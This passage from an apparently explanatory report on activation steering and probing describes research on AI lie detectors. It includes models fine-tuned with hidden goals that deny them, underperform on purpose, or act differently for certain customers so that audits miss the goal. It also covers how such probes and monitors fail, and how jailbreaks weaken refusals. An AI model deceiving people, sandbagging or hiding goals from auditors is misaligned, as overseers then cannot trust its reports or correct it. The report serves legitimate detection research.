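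In practice the two directions are sometimes very close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more. (In the example above, the similarity is 0.74.) The study suggests that logistic regression may be preferable when the groups are hard to separate, but that doesn't follow for steering, because logistic regression moves the direction away from the difference in means to classify better. A practical advantage of logistic regression is that it supplies a cut-off for deciding which tokens need steering.

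The length of training also affects how far apart the directions are. Im and Li show that if the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent points close to the difference in means, and exactly along it when there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Later steps can move the weights well away from that direction, especially when there are few examples. Two researchers who report using logistic regression may therefore have quite different vectors.

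*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason not to trust clean separation. In datasets where steering worked less well, the positive and negative activations could overlap along the difference in means but did not overlap along the directions that classifiers had learned. They were still less separated along those learned directions than in datasets where steering worked well. A classifier can therefore separate the two groups completely even when the behaviour is hard to steer.

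### The theoretical case for difference in means

Labels may not match the concept a model uses. For example, human labels for truth include common misconceptions. In a 2023 post for EleutherAI, an AI research group, Nora Belrose worked out which direction is safest to add when the labels don't match.

The proof treats the model's own concept as a linear score, β·x + α, where x is the activation and β is an unknown direction. It assumes that this score predicts the dataset's labels better than a constant guess would. β must then have a positive dot product with the difference in means, δ. If the dot product were zero or negative, the positive examples would score no higher on average than the negative ones, and under the usual loss functions for classification, such a score can't predict the labels better than a constant guess.

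Adding δ therefore raises the model's score whatever β is, and no other direction is guaranteed to do so. If δ = (1, 0), for example, β can be any vector with a positive first number, such as (0.1, −5). With that β, adding δ raises the score by 0.1. Adding (0.8, 0.6), which also has length 1 and points in a broadly similar direction, changes the score by 0.08 − 3 = −2.92. A researcher who knew β would add β instead of δ.

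In a follow-up, EleutherAI extended the argument from adding a concept to erasing it. If p is the share of positive examples, the edit subtracts (1 − p)δ from each positive activation and adds pδ to each negative one. The two groups then have the same average, so no linear classifier can predict an activation's group better than a constant guess.

Adding δ is worst-case optimal, but this guarantees only the sign of the change, which can be arbitrarily small. The guarantee also requires the concept to be linear and the averages to be exact, whereas a researcher can only estimate the averages from a sample. If the pairs share a side effect, such as a difference in length, δ still contains it.

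Im and Li give a different argument. They look for the constant vector v that, when added to every negative activation, minimises the average squared distance between the results and their positive partners. This vector is the average of the pair differences, because the mean of a set of points minimises the average squared distance to them.

This holds for any pairs whose averages are finite, but even the best constant vector can leave most of the distance in place. In the example with a confound of ±3, adding (1, 0) reduces the average squared distance only from 10 to 9. The criterion also weights every direction in activation space equally, though the model's output may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. So the theorem alone isn't enough to show that adding the difference in means will change behaviour most.

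### What happened in tests

Im and Li tested the estimators on seven behaviours with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, always at the same layer. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the average probability, in per cent, of the wanted answer. For open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, and they took the difference between the ratings with the vector added and with it subtracted. "One-boxing" is a choice in a decision-theory puzzle.

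| Behaviour | Choice: difference in means | Choice: classifier | Choice: PCA | Open: difference in means | Open: classifier | Open: PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 68.9 | 41.7 | 46.7 | 0.22 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Accepting correction | 85.7 | 79.5 | 64.3 | 2.28 | 7.58 | −0.16 |
| One-boxing | 65.1 | 54.0 | 50.8 | 2.66 | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 79.2 | 64.5 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.04 |
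| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 40.3 | 36.2 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 43.1 | 54.5 | 0.89 | 1.46 | 0.14 |
| Wealth-seeking | 63.8 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 0.12 |

The difference in means performed best on every behaviour in the multiple-choice test. On open-ended questions it performed best on four of the seven behaviours, but the classifier had larger margins where it did best, and it averaged 1.65 points over all seven, compared with 1.09 for the difference in means. The open-ended results are much more mixed than Im and Li suggest when they conclude that the difference in means performs best.

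The vectors also had different lengths. Im and Li scaled the PCA vector to length 1 and the classifier vector to one standard deviation along its direction, but left the difference in means at its natural length. They then tried multipliers from 0.5 to 3 for multiple choice. In their plots for accepting correction, the classifier vector points in a similar direction to the difference in means but is much shorter. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to steering strength, and comparing vectors of equal length would show how much.

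In another test, they kept only the questions on which the unsteered model already favoured the wanted answer. On these questions, the difference in means lowered the probability of that answer by 7 to 53 points for each of the seven behaviours, while the classifier vector raised it by 1 to 12 points for each. Im and Li's criterion only concerns moving negative activations towards positive ones, so it doesn't cover activations that are already positive.

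Other comparisons mostly favour the difference in means. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, call it the most common kind of steering vector and cite four works that found it better than the alternatives, including the original paper on Inference-Time Intervention and Im and Li's. They also point out that it makes a very simple classifier, which uses a cut-off halfway between the two averages to assign each activation to the nearer one. The difference in means is a sensible default, particularly when there are few pairs, because it requires no training and no estimate of how the noise in an activation's different numbers is correlated. For activations of 4,096 numbers, that estimate would have about 8.4 million distinct entries.

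### Subspaces and random projections

Several proposals from 2026 keep the difference in means but change the space in which researchers compute or apply it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* filters out directions that other concepts share. Its method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, first computes the average activation for each of many concepts and takes the average of those averages as a common centre. The starting vector runs from this centre to the target concept's average. The method then gives every direction a value:

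value = mean squared score of the target's texts − r × mean squared score of the other concepts' texts

The method measures scores from the common centre, and r sets how heavily it penalises shared variation. It keeps the k mutually orthogonal directions with the highest values and removes all other components from the starting vector. The direction for a topic that varies across all the concepts gets a low value, so the method mostly removes it.

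The researchers tested the method on three models and four kinds of task, and it beat the other steering methods in all 12 combinations. On AxBench, scored from 0 to 2, it beat the ordinary difference in means by 0.36 to 0.47 points. With Gemma 2 9B, for example, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.84, though asking for the concept in the prompt reached 1.03. Applying only the filter to the ordinary difference in means added 0.28 to 0.36 points, so most of the gain comes from the filter. In a blind test, 23 people rated 296 answers and gave the method an average of 1.01, compared with 0.50 for the next-best steering method.

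The gains elsewhere vary. For personality traits in Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 83.1 out of 100, and the next-best method scored 82.9. The researchers tuned k and r separately for each concept, but with fixed values the method still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. It needs data on other concepts, but five to ten provided most of the benefit, and the score was lower with 50 than with 20.

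Discarding variation is a mistake if a concept takes several forms. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) sorts the unwanted and wanted activations into clusters and computes a vector from each unwanted cluster to each wanted one. It then expresses these vectors as their average plus principal components, whose strengths depend on the input. In the two-dimensional example, the average would be (1, 0) and the component (0, 1), with a coefficient of +3 for some inputs and −3 for others. Adding the component would be useful if the second number distinguished two ways of being polite, but harmful if it only measured length.

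Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, address a case where the difference in means contains no information. Suppose one group's activations are −1 and 1 and the other's are −3 and 3. Both groups average zero, although they differ. If we halve every negative number, the averages become 0.25 and 0.75.

HiDRA multiplies each activation by a fixed random matrix to obtain a longer vector, typically of 8,192 numbers, and shrinks the negative entries. It computes and adds the difference in means in this larger space, then reverses both steps to return to an ordinary activation. The method needs no training, but the extra multiplications take time and memory whenever the model runs.

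On TruthfulQA, the researchers scored each model by multiplying its share of true answers by its share of informative ones. For Gemma 2 2B, this score rose from 38.5% without steering to 40.6% with an existing method based on averages and 42.2% with HiDRA. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 34.9%, 37.1% and 39.1%. These gains are weak evidence because the researchers used only 81 questions and split them between computing the vector and testing it. With about 40 test questions, one answer changes the share of true answers by 2.5 points. For Gemma, that share fell from 70% without steering to 62.5% with either method, so the higher combined score came from more informative answers.

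The multiple-choice results are stronger. On Gemma 2 9B, HiDRA suppressed all six behaviours more than the ordinary difference in means did, and promoted five of them more. For made-up facts, subtracting HiDRA's vector cut the probability of the answer matching the behaviour from 29% to 8%, while subtracting the ordinary vector cut it to 24%. Pham and colleagues tried the same multipliers for both methods, but a multiplier of 2 in HiDRA's longer vector may not produce the same shift as in the ordinary method once HiDRA has converted the vector back. Some of HiDRA's advantage may therefore come from stronger steering, as in Im and Li's comparison.

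## Reading a concept from a model's activations

A reading vector can score any activation, including activations from texts that were not used to compute it. To use the vector as a monitor, a researcher scores each token as the model generates it and sets a score threshold for raising an alarm.

To detect dishonesty, the monitor adds up a token's honesty scores over a chosen set of layers and reverses the sign:

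dishonesty score at a token = −(sum over chosen layers of activation · honesty vector)

If three layers give honesty scores of 0.5, −1.1 and −1.4 for one token, the sum is −2.0, and flipping its sign gives a dishonesty score of 2.0. Averaging these scores over an answer's tokens gives a score for the whole answer.

A score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, because activations are larger in some models and layers than in others. The researcher therefore runs the monitor on ordinary answers, assumes that nearly all of them are honest, and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. That 1% is the false-positive rate. The monitor's recall is the share of lies that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. Monitoring takes little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations and the monitor adds only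 a few dot products per token.

### The honesty detector of 2023

Zou and colleagues computed their honesty vector from the pairs described earlier, in which the same true statement follows an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The vector distinguished the two conditions with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind.

They then tested the method on prompts that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. They asked Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chatbot, what it would tell a teacher after copying a friend's homework, and it admitted the copying. When they asked what it would tell the police after killing someone, it claimed self-defence. The scores over the first 40 tokens showed much more dishonesty in the second answer. However, the two answers were also about different topics, which could explain some of the difference.

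The finished detector adds up the scores from the middle 20 layers, where reading worked best. In one demonstration, the model played a student who got a D−, threw away the teacher's gradebook and then had to report a grade. It first said it would report the D−, but when the researchers asked what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, it chose to claim a B+, and the dishonesty score rose. Even when it answered honestly, the model gave D only a slightly higher probability (39.8%) than C (37.3%).

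The detector also responded to the phrase "say that I did better" in the honest answer, in a sentence about resisting the temptation to lie. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that the vector also picks up thoughts about lying. They may be right, but someone using the detector to catch lies would count this response as a false alarm.

Their indicator for immorality had a similar problem. It responded as intended when the model processed the idea of threatening children with a firearm for money, but it also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. The researchers suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral acts, and that the indicator may not reliably track intent. They left a full evaluation of lie detection to later research.

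### Truthfulness on question sets

The detector's examples are anecdotes, but the same researchers also ran larger tests of reading, using multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. They compared three ways of getting an answer from Llama 2 chat models. Standard scoring picks the option whose text the model finds most probable. A prompting heuristic asks the model how truthful each option is, using seven expressions with values from −1 to 1, and averages the values by the probability the model gives to each expression. LAT instead picks the option with the highest score along a truthfulness direction. The accuracies in per cent were:

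| Llama 2 chat model | Standard scoring | Prompting heuristic | LAT, with three sets of example texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13 billion parameters | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70 billion parameters | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

LAT beat standard scoring by a wide margin at every model size. Its lead over the heuristic was much less consistent, and with one set of example texts it did slightly worse than the heuristic on the medium-sized model.

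On five other question sets, Zou and colleagues compared LAT with few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2, LAT did better on all five, by 0.8 points (CommonsenseQA) to 10.8 points (OpenbookQA and RACE). Prompting did better for some models on some sets. The largest model scored 75.1% with LAT and 78.5% with prompting on CommonsenseQA, and the smallest scored 45.9% with LAT and 46.2% with prompting on RACE. LAT used no more examples than the prompts did, though choosing the layer and sign again relied on labels.

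These results come from 2023 models, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model's answers conflict with what its activations encode. They did show that a simple linear score can be more accurate than a model's own answers, which is why many researchers went on to build lie detectors using such scores.

### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment on a direction, which support different conclusions:

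| Evidence | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Uses scores along the direction to predict the concept in new texts | The activations contain information that goes along with the concept |
| Manipulation | Adds or subtracts the direction and compares the output with an unaltered run | Changing the direction changes behaviour |
| Termination | Removes the activations' component along the direction and measures the loss in performance | The task depends on the direction |
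| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then restores only the direction | The direction is enough to bring the performance back |

Removing a component is simple arithmetic. In the toy model from the start of the report, the activation (2, −1, 3) had a score of 3.6 along the honesty direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting 3.6 times the direction leaves (−0.16, −1, 0.12), which has a score of zero. If the model then performs as well as before, the direction may be irrelevant, or the model may hold the same information along another direction. Recovery experiments are harder to do well because the researcher must first remove every trace of the concept.

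Most of the 2023 experiments tested correlation or manipulation, and those on utility also included a termination test. One of the more demanding correlation tests concerned risk. The researchers extracted separate directions for probability, utility and risk, and had a larger model list five likely consequences of each action. They then calculated an expected loss from the probability and utility scores of those consequences. This loss rose roughly in line with the action's score along the risk direction, especially in earlier layers. Three unrelated directions seem unlikely to agree like this, but alarming words in the text could still have raised both the expected loss and the risk score.

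Even all four kinds of evidence together do not establish what the direction represents. For instance, if honesty and obedience always occur together in the examples, a direction for obedience could pass every test for an honesty direction.

### Does the model know the truth?

Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it asserts what it believes, so a model with mistaken beliefs can be honest without being truthful. They attribute the low standard scores on TruthfulQA largely to dishonesty, meaning that the model gives answers that conflict with its internal concept of truth. They also suggest that larger models may be less honest, because accuracy rises with size under the heuristic but not under standard scoring.

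The 70-billion-parameter model's results fit this explanation poorly. LAT beat standard scoring by 36 to 40 points, but asking the model to rate each option's truthfulness on a seven-step scale recovers 29 of those points, so the model is hardly concealing those answers. Standard scoring measures how probable each sentence is as text, and a popular misconception can be very probable because many people repeat it. The explanation fits the smallest model better, since LAT beat the ratings by more than 20 points, though a small model may also be bad at using the scale.

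Another objection is that a direction can separate true from false statements without representing the model's belief. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, argue that linear probes often learn surface wording instead. They cite earlier work that found truth directions for different tasks can be at right angles, which would be odd if each represented the model's single concept of truth.

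One reply is to define belief in a way that researchers can check. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, count a model as believing a statement if any of three conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool.
- The model asserts the statement reliably once the researcher removes whatever pressure it was under to deny it.
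- The model did well in training that it could not have done well in without absorbing the statement.

A lie detector then looks for statements that the model believes to be false in this sense, so researchers don't have to decide whether the model intends to deceive. These conditions make experiments possible, but the last one is hard to verify because a model can often learn to give the right outputs in more than one way.

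### Obedience, personas and probability

Researchers can show that a probe tracks something other than belief by constructing examples where the two differ. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight earlier probes this way, including a replication of the 2023 honesty vector. It reports AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe rates a random truthful answer as more honest than a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always gets the order wrong scores 0.

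In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B for the sum of 7 and 6 with the answer in square brackets, and compared "(13)" with "[11]". Only the wrong answer follows the formatting instruction. The 2023 honesty vector scored 0.069, so it nearly always rated the wrong answer as more honest.

The pairs used to build the vector probably explain this. A model that states a truth after being told to be untruthful is disobeying, so honesty and obedience coincide in every pair. The vector did better in other tests, scoring 0.588 when false answers were more probable than true ones and a perfect 1.000 when the prompt described a character who privately believed something false.

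In the main experiment, the researchers told models to play a role, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected false answers to factual questions along with the ordinary assistant's true answers. Most of the earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, but they could have done so by detecting the persona in the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt, the 2023 vector's score fell from 0.921 to 0.824, and the scores of some other probes fell below 0.5.

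They then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding questions that came with an instruction to answer wrongly, so that the true answer was the disobedient one. It scored 0.976 on the persona test with the shared prompt, and at least 0.900 on every persona test in all three models they studied. It also passed the obedience test perfectly, which is less impressive because they had designed its training data for it. The result shows that much of the trouble comes from the training pairs and that better pairs can fix it. More confounds probably remain, since another probe passed all the confound tests on Gemma 4 but scored only 0.171 on the persona test.

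Whether a flat-earther persona is lying when it says the Earth is flat depends on whether it is judged by its own beliefs or the ordinary assistant's. Von Klinski and colleagues use the beliefs that the ordinary assistant states when it has no incentive to lie, because false information can harm a user whatever role the model is playing. If the persona's beliefs are used instead, a probe that rates its answer as honest is working correctly.

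### False alarms and transfer

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be of little use as a monitor, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor needs a threshold that honest answers rarely trigger. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsified reports by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and obtained an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 2% false positives, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified reports, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

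A high score from a probe is weak evidence that it has found the speaker's belief. In this experiment, the agents were Gemini models, but the researchers ran records of the agents' work through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and took the activations from that model. The probe therefore had no access to what Gemini internally represented as true. It still separated the cases well, presumably because the records themselves contained signs of falsification.

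The threshold is easy to get wrong. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a classifier on nearly the same honesty pairs as the 2023 vector, and reported that it caught at least 96% of lies in a role-play test with 1% false positives. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this result only by keeping an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the classifier averages its scores over an answer. When they set the threshold using whole answers, the classifier caught 73.2% of lies.

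Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce many false alarms if lies are rare. If 1 in 1,000 answers is a lie, then out of 100,000 answers the classifier would catch 73 of the 100 lies and also flag 999 honest answers, so only about 1 in 15 flagged answers would be a lie. The flags could still help in choosing which answers a person or a second model should check, but a single flag isn't enough to act on.

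Researchers disagree about whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so the larger figure is an upper limit. Their experiments with synthetic data suggest that it is achievable when the type is known in advance. The pair of instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. However, when Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data from this work on 31 models, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

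*Truth as a Trajectory* instead proposes reading how activations change between layers. If an activation is (5, 1) after one layer and (5, 3) after the next, the change is (0, 2). Subtracting removes the constant 5, which might represent the topic or a particular word. Damirchi and colleagues first tried simple measures such as the size of each change, but none worked consistently. They then trained a small neural network on the whole sequence of changes. They report that it transfers between tasks better than linear probes do, and that it is better at telling quoted toxic language from toxic intent, which is close to the "use the gun" problem. The drawback is that the network doesn't give researchers a single direction that they can inspect or add to the activations.

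### Models trained to lie

Most tests so far use prompts that tell or pressure a model to say something false. A model that had learned during training to hide a goal would be a more serious case. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to create a test for this by training 13 models with hidden behaviours, such as assuming that the user is a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. One of these models translated "I went to the bakery" with the feminine French form "allée", and its written reasoning mentioned the user's gender before the model denied knowing it.

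That reasoning matters because a model fine-tuned to say something false may not be lying. It might have come to believe the falsehood, or it might repeat it without representing the truth at all. The researchers examined seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. On about 18 to 20% of the relevant questions, Llama 3.3 70B, a popular base for these models, also claimed to have behaviours that nobody had trained into it. Earlier results with these models, good or bad, are therefore hard to interpret.

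Detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse on the new models. The paper's version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 to 0.52, barely above guessing. The paper's own probe, which reads the activation at the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both had an AUROC of 0.75, so the activations still contained some signal, but a threshold set on ordinary answers no longer separated lies from truthful answers well.

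A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82. The comparison favours it because the researchers kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They acknowledge that the test is circular. Proving that a model is lying already requires a way to detect its real belief, so the test excludes lies that no method can detect. They conclude that current detectors might contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

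Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, reported much better results in October 2026, including on seven models from that study. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Besides linear probes, they used a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens at once. Nearly all the lies in the training data contradict something in the conversation or a well-known fact, so that the labels don't depend on what a particular model believes.

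The researchers first tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a secret task alongside the user's. After each action, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one benchmark, against 97.7% for the strongest language model that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false positive rate, the advantage on one agent was larger, at 25 to 28 points of recall. But the researchers set that threshold using the test data, so the false positive rate could differ on other data. They also found that false positives may be a problem in real deployments.

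Linear probes nearly matched the other probes on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 they reached only 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the transformer probe. Accuracy rose with more training data and had not levelled off at the full training set, which is some evidence that a general detector could work.

For hidden goals, the researchers compared a model's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of goals it didn't have. The transformer probe's AUROC was above 90% for five of eight models, just over 80% for two, and 63% for one trained to do badly at mathematics. The AUROC for that model rose to 93% after the conversation included an example of its deliberate underperformance, so the model may not have represented the goal until then.

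Reading activations may not have been necessary. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This simple method had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, slightly above the transformer probe's 90.8%.

The eighth model had a hidden goal that it pursued only with enterprise customers. When its prompt described the user as one, it steered questions about graphics processors towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, with 2% false positives, but flagged only 2% of its denials when free customers asked about the same goal. An auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would therefore have found almost no evidence of the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona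 for free customers, one that in some sense believes it has no such goal.

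## Changing behaviour through activations

To steer a model with a vector, a researcher has to choose how to combine the vector with each activation, where to apply it, and how strongly.

### Three operations

Zou and colleagues use three rules. For an activation h and a vector v, they are:

- Addition gives h + v, or h − v to suppress the concept.
- Signed addition gives h + v if the score h · v is positive, and h − v if it is negative.
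- Projection gives h − (h · v / |v|²) v, which removes the activation's component along v.

For the first two, the researcher usually multiplies v by a steering strength. With v = (1, 0) and a strength of 1, the results for two activations are:

| Activation | Addition | Signed addition | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |

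The two activations start 4 units apart. Addition shifts both by the same amount, so they stay 4 apart. Signed addition increases the distance to 6, and projection removes the difference between them. The second number in each activation never changes, because v is zero there.

Adding or subtracting a vector suits cases where the researcher wants more or less of a concept whatever the input. For example, Zou and colleagues computed a vector for memorised text by comparing famous literary openings with imitations written by GPT-4. Without steering, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 completed 89.3% of popular quotations word for word. Subtracting the vector cut this to 37.9%, while applying a random vector cut it only to 87.4%. The random vector serves as a control, because a large enough change to the activations in any direction would stop a model from reciting accurately.

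### Steering a model to refuse

Signed addition is meant for cases where the right behaviour depends on the input. Zou and colleagues computed a harmfulness vector for the chatbot Vicuna-13B from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. They used it to distinguish new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added jailbreaks, text designed to get round a model's safeguards, even though the model then often complied. They concluded that the model still represented these requests as harmful and that something else made it answer.

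Strengthening the harmfulness signal might therefore restore the refusals. However, plain addition makes every request look more harmful, including harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first number of its activation is above −1.5. Plain addition turns the harmless activation (−2, 1) into (−1, 1), so the model refuses. Signed addition turns it into (−3, 1), which is further below the threshold.

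The researchers tested both operations on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. They reported how often the model followed harmless instructions, and the table below counts the rest as refusals. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful instructions refused, then the percentage of harmless instructions refused.

| Prompt | No steering | Addition | Signed addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 99 / 6 | 99 / 14 | 99 / 12 |
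| With a hand-written jailbreak | 65 / 2 | 78 / 5 | 84 / 4 |
| With an automatically generated jailbreak | 16 / 2 | 81 / 8 | 83 / 8 |

Plain addition made the model refuse more harmless requests than signed addition did, but by at most 2 percentage points, or about 5 requests out of 250. Signed addition had its clearest advantage on harmful requests with a hand-written jailbreak, where the model refused 6 percentage points more often than with plain addition.

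Signed addition also doubled the refusal rate for harmless instructions without a jailbreak, from 6% to 12%, although it should have pushed those requests away from refusal. This is possibly because the operation changes direction at a score of zero, and harmless requests may score above zero. If harmless requests score around 1 and harmful ones around 5, signed addition pushes both towards refusal, as plain addition does, while a cut-off of 3 would separate them.

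Steering can also weaken a model's refusals.

### Layer, site and tokens

A vector usually works best in the middle or later-middle layers. The model needs some layers to form the concept, and the edit needs some layers after it to affect the output. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), Lee, Padhi and colleagues searched by hand for the layers where adding a vector made models refuse. They chose layers 17 to 24 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and layers 10 to 20 of 24 for a small Qwen model, with a separate vector for each layer. Many researchers instead edit only the layer that does best on a chosen measure.

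Within a layer, most researchers steer either the residual stream or the outputs of selected attention heads. Torop and colleagues steer inside the heads. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much attention the first pays to the second, and the head outputs an average of the values, weighted by attention. Adding a vector to these has different effects:

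- Adding a vector to every value adds the same vector to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to 1.
- Adding a vector to the query shifts attention towards tokens whose keys point in a similar direction.
- Adding the same vector to every key has no effect, because it raises all the scores for a given query equally.

For a query vector q with strength α, the ratio of the attention on token i to the attention on token j is multiplied by

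exp(α q · (key i − key j) / √d)

where d is the number of entries in each key. If the expression in the exponent equals 1.1, the ratio roughly triples, so two tokens that each received half of the attention now receive 75% and 25%. Steering the queries, the values or both gave the best results in 13 of 16 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. This gives more control than editing the residual stream, but the researcher has to choose heads as well as layers, and sometimes two strengths.

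The researcher also has to choose which tokens' activations to edit. Torop and colleagues add the vector at every token, including those in the prompt. Editing only the answer doesn't change how the model processes the question, which matters if the vector could distort the model's interpretation of it. Editing the prompt can affect the whole answer even if the researcher then stops steering, because later tokens attend to the prompt.

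### Steering strength and fluency

Steering strength has no standard value. Lee and colleagues used 1.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 4 for the small Qwen model and 26 for another small model, Danube 3. These numbers can't be compared directly because activations differ in size between models, and a vector of length 4 changes an activation of length 20 much more than it changes one of length 100. The total shift also depends on how many layers are edited. If a researcher adds the same vector at eight layers and the model's own computation doesn't counteract it, the total shift is eight times the vector.

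A weak vector may do nothing, and a very strong one makes the text repetitive or incoherent, as in the early experiment on restaurant reviews. This is probably partly because transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before the attention module and the small network process it. Suppose for simplicity that the rescaling divides an activation by its length. The activation (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher adds 1 to the first number before rescaling, the result is (0.71, 0.71). If they add 20 instead, the result is (0.99, 0.17), so the second number is about a fifth of what it would have been without the edit. That number might have held the grammar or topic of the sentence, and it now has much less effect on the later modules even though the researcher never changed it directly.

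*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation without changing its length. It picks a plane that contains the concept's direction and turns the part of the activation in that plane to a chosen angle. For example, if that part is (3, 4), turning it fully towards the first axis gives (5, 0). The rotation still overwrites whatever else the plane represented. An adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive score along the concept's direction.

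Another approach is to steer no more strongly than necessary. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) first uses a classifier to check whether a prompt concerns shutting the model down. It then tries up to five steering strengths and keeps the smallest one that changes the response enough and meets a condition on the model's output probabilities. Testing several strengths for each prompt takes more computation, but it avoids steering every prompt as strongly as the hardest ones require.

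### Contrast vectors

Contrast vectors change with the input, unlike a reading vector, which pushes every activation in the same direction whatever the question. To make a model more truthful, Zou and colleagues run it on the same question twice, once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer". At each chosen layer, they subtract the second activation from the first and add a fraction of the difference to the activations of the ordinary run.

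When a researcher edits several layers, the order of the edits matters. Suppose they compute the contrast vectors for layers 10 and 13 before editing either layer. The edit at layer 10 changes everything that reaches layer 13, so the vector for layer 13 describes activations that the model no longer has. For example, suppose the layers in between pass on a truthfulness score but cap it at 3. Before any edit, the two instructions give scores of 2 and 0, a difference of 2. If the edit at layer 10 raises both scores by 2, they become 4 and 2, which the cap reduces to 3 and 2. The correct difference at layer 13 is now 1, half the value computed in advance.

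Zou and colleagues therefore start with the earliest layer. They compute its contrast vector and apply the edit, then compute the vector for the next layer with the earlier edit in place, and so on. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, they edited every third layer from 10 to 37 with a strength of 0.25. They chose these settings using a small set of examples that the model had generated itself.

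This takes more than three times the usual inference compute, because the model has to process the two opposed prompts as well as the ordinary one.

### Low-Rank Representation Adaptation

LoRRA moves this cost into training. It teaches the model to produce the shifted activations without the opposed prompts, by training small additional weight matrices, called adapters, while the original weights stay frozen. For one training example, the procedure is:

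1. Take an instruction and its answer from a general dataset, and write three versions of the prompt: neutral, positive (such as "Give a truthful answer") and negative.
2. Run the original model on all three. At each target layer, subtract the negative activation from the positive one to get the contrast vector.
3. Set the target to the original model's neutral activation plus α times the contrast vector. The researcher can also add β times a fixed reading vector.
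4. Run the model with adapters on the neutral prompt and measure how far its activations are from the target.
5. Adjust the adapters to reduce this distance, ignoring tokens before the answer.

The loss at one layer is

|activation with adapters − (original activation + α × contrast vector + β × reading vector)|

Suppose the original neutral activation is (2, 1), the contrast vector is (0.4, 0.1), α is 5 and β is 0. The target is then (4, 1.5). If the model with adapters produces (3, 1.5), the loss is 1, and training adjusts the adapters to raise the first number.

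LoRRA trains its adapters to reproduce an exaggerated version of the difference that the instructions make, so any flaw in those instructions carries over to the adapters. The loss does not measure whether the answer is correct. Researchers have since trained adapters in a similar way on answers that people preferred.

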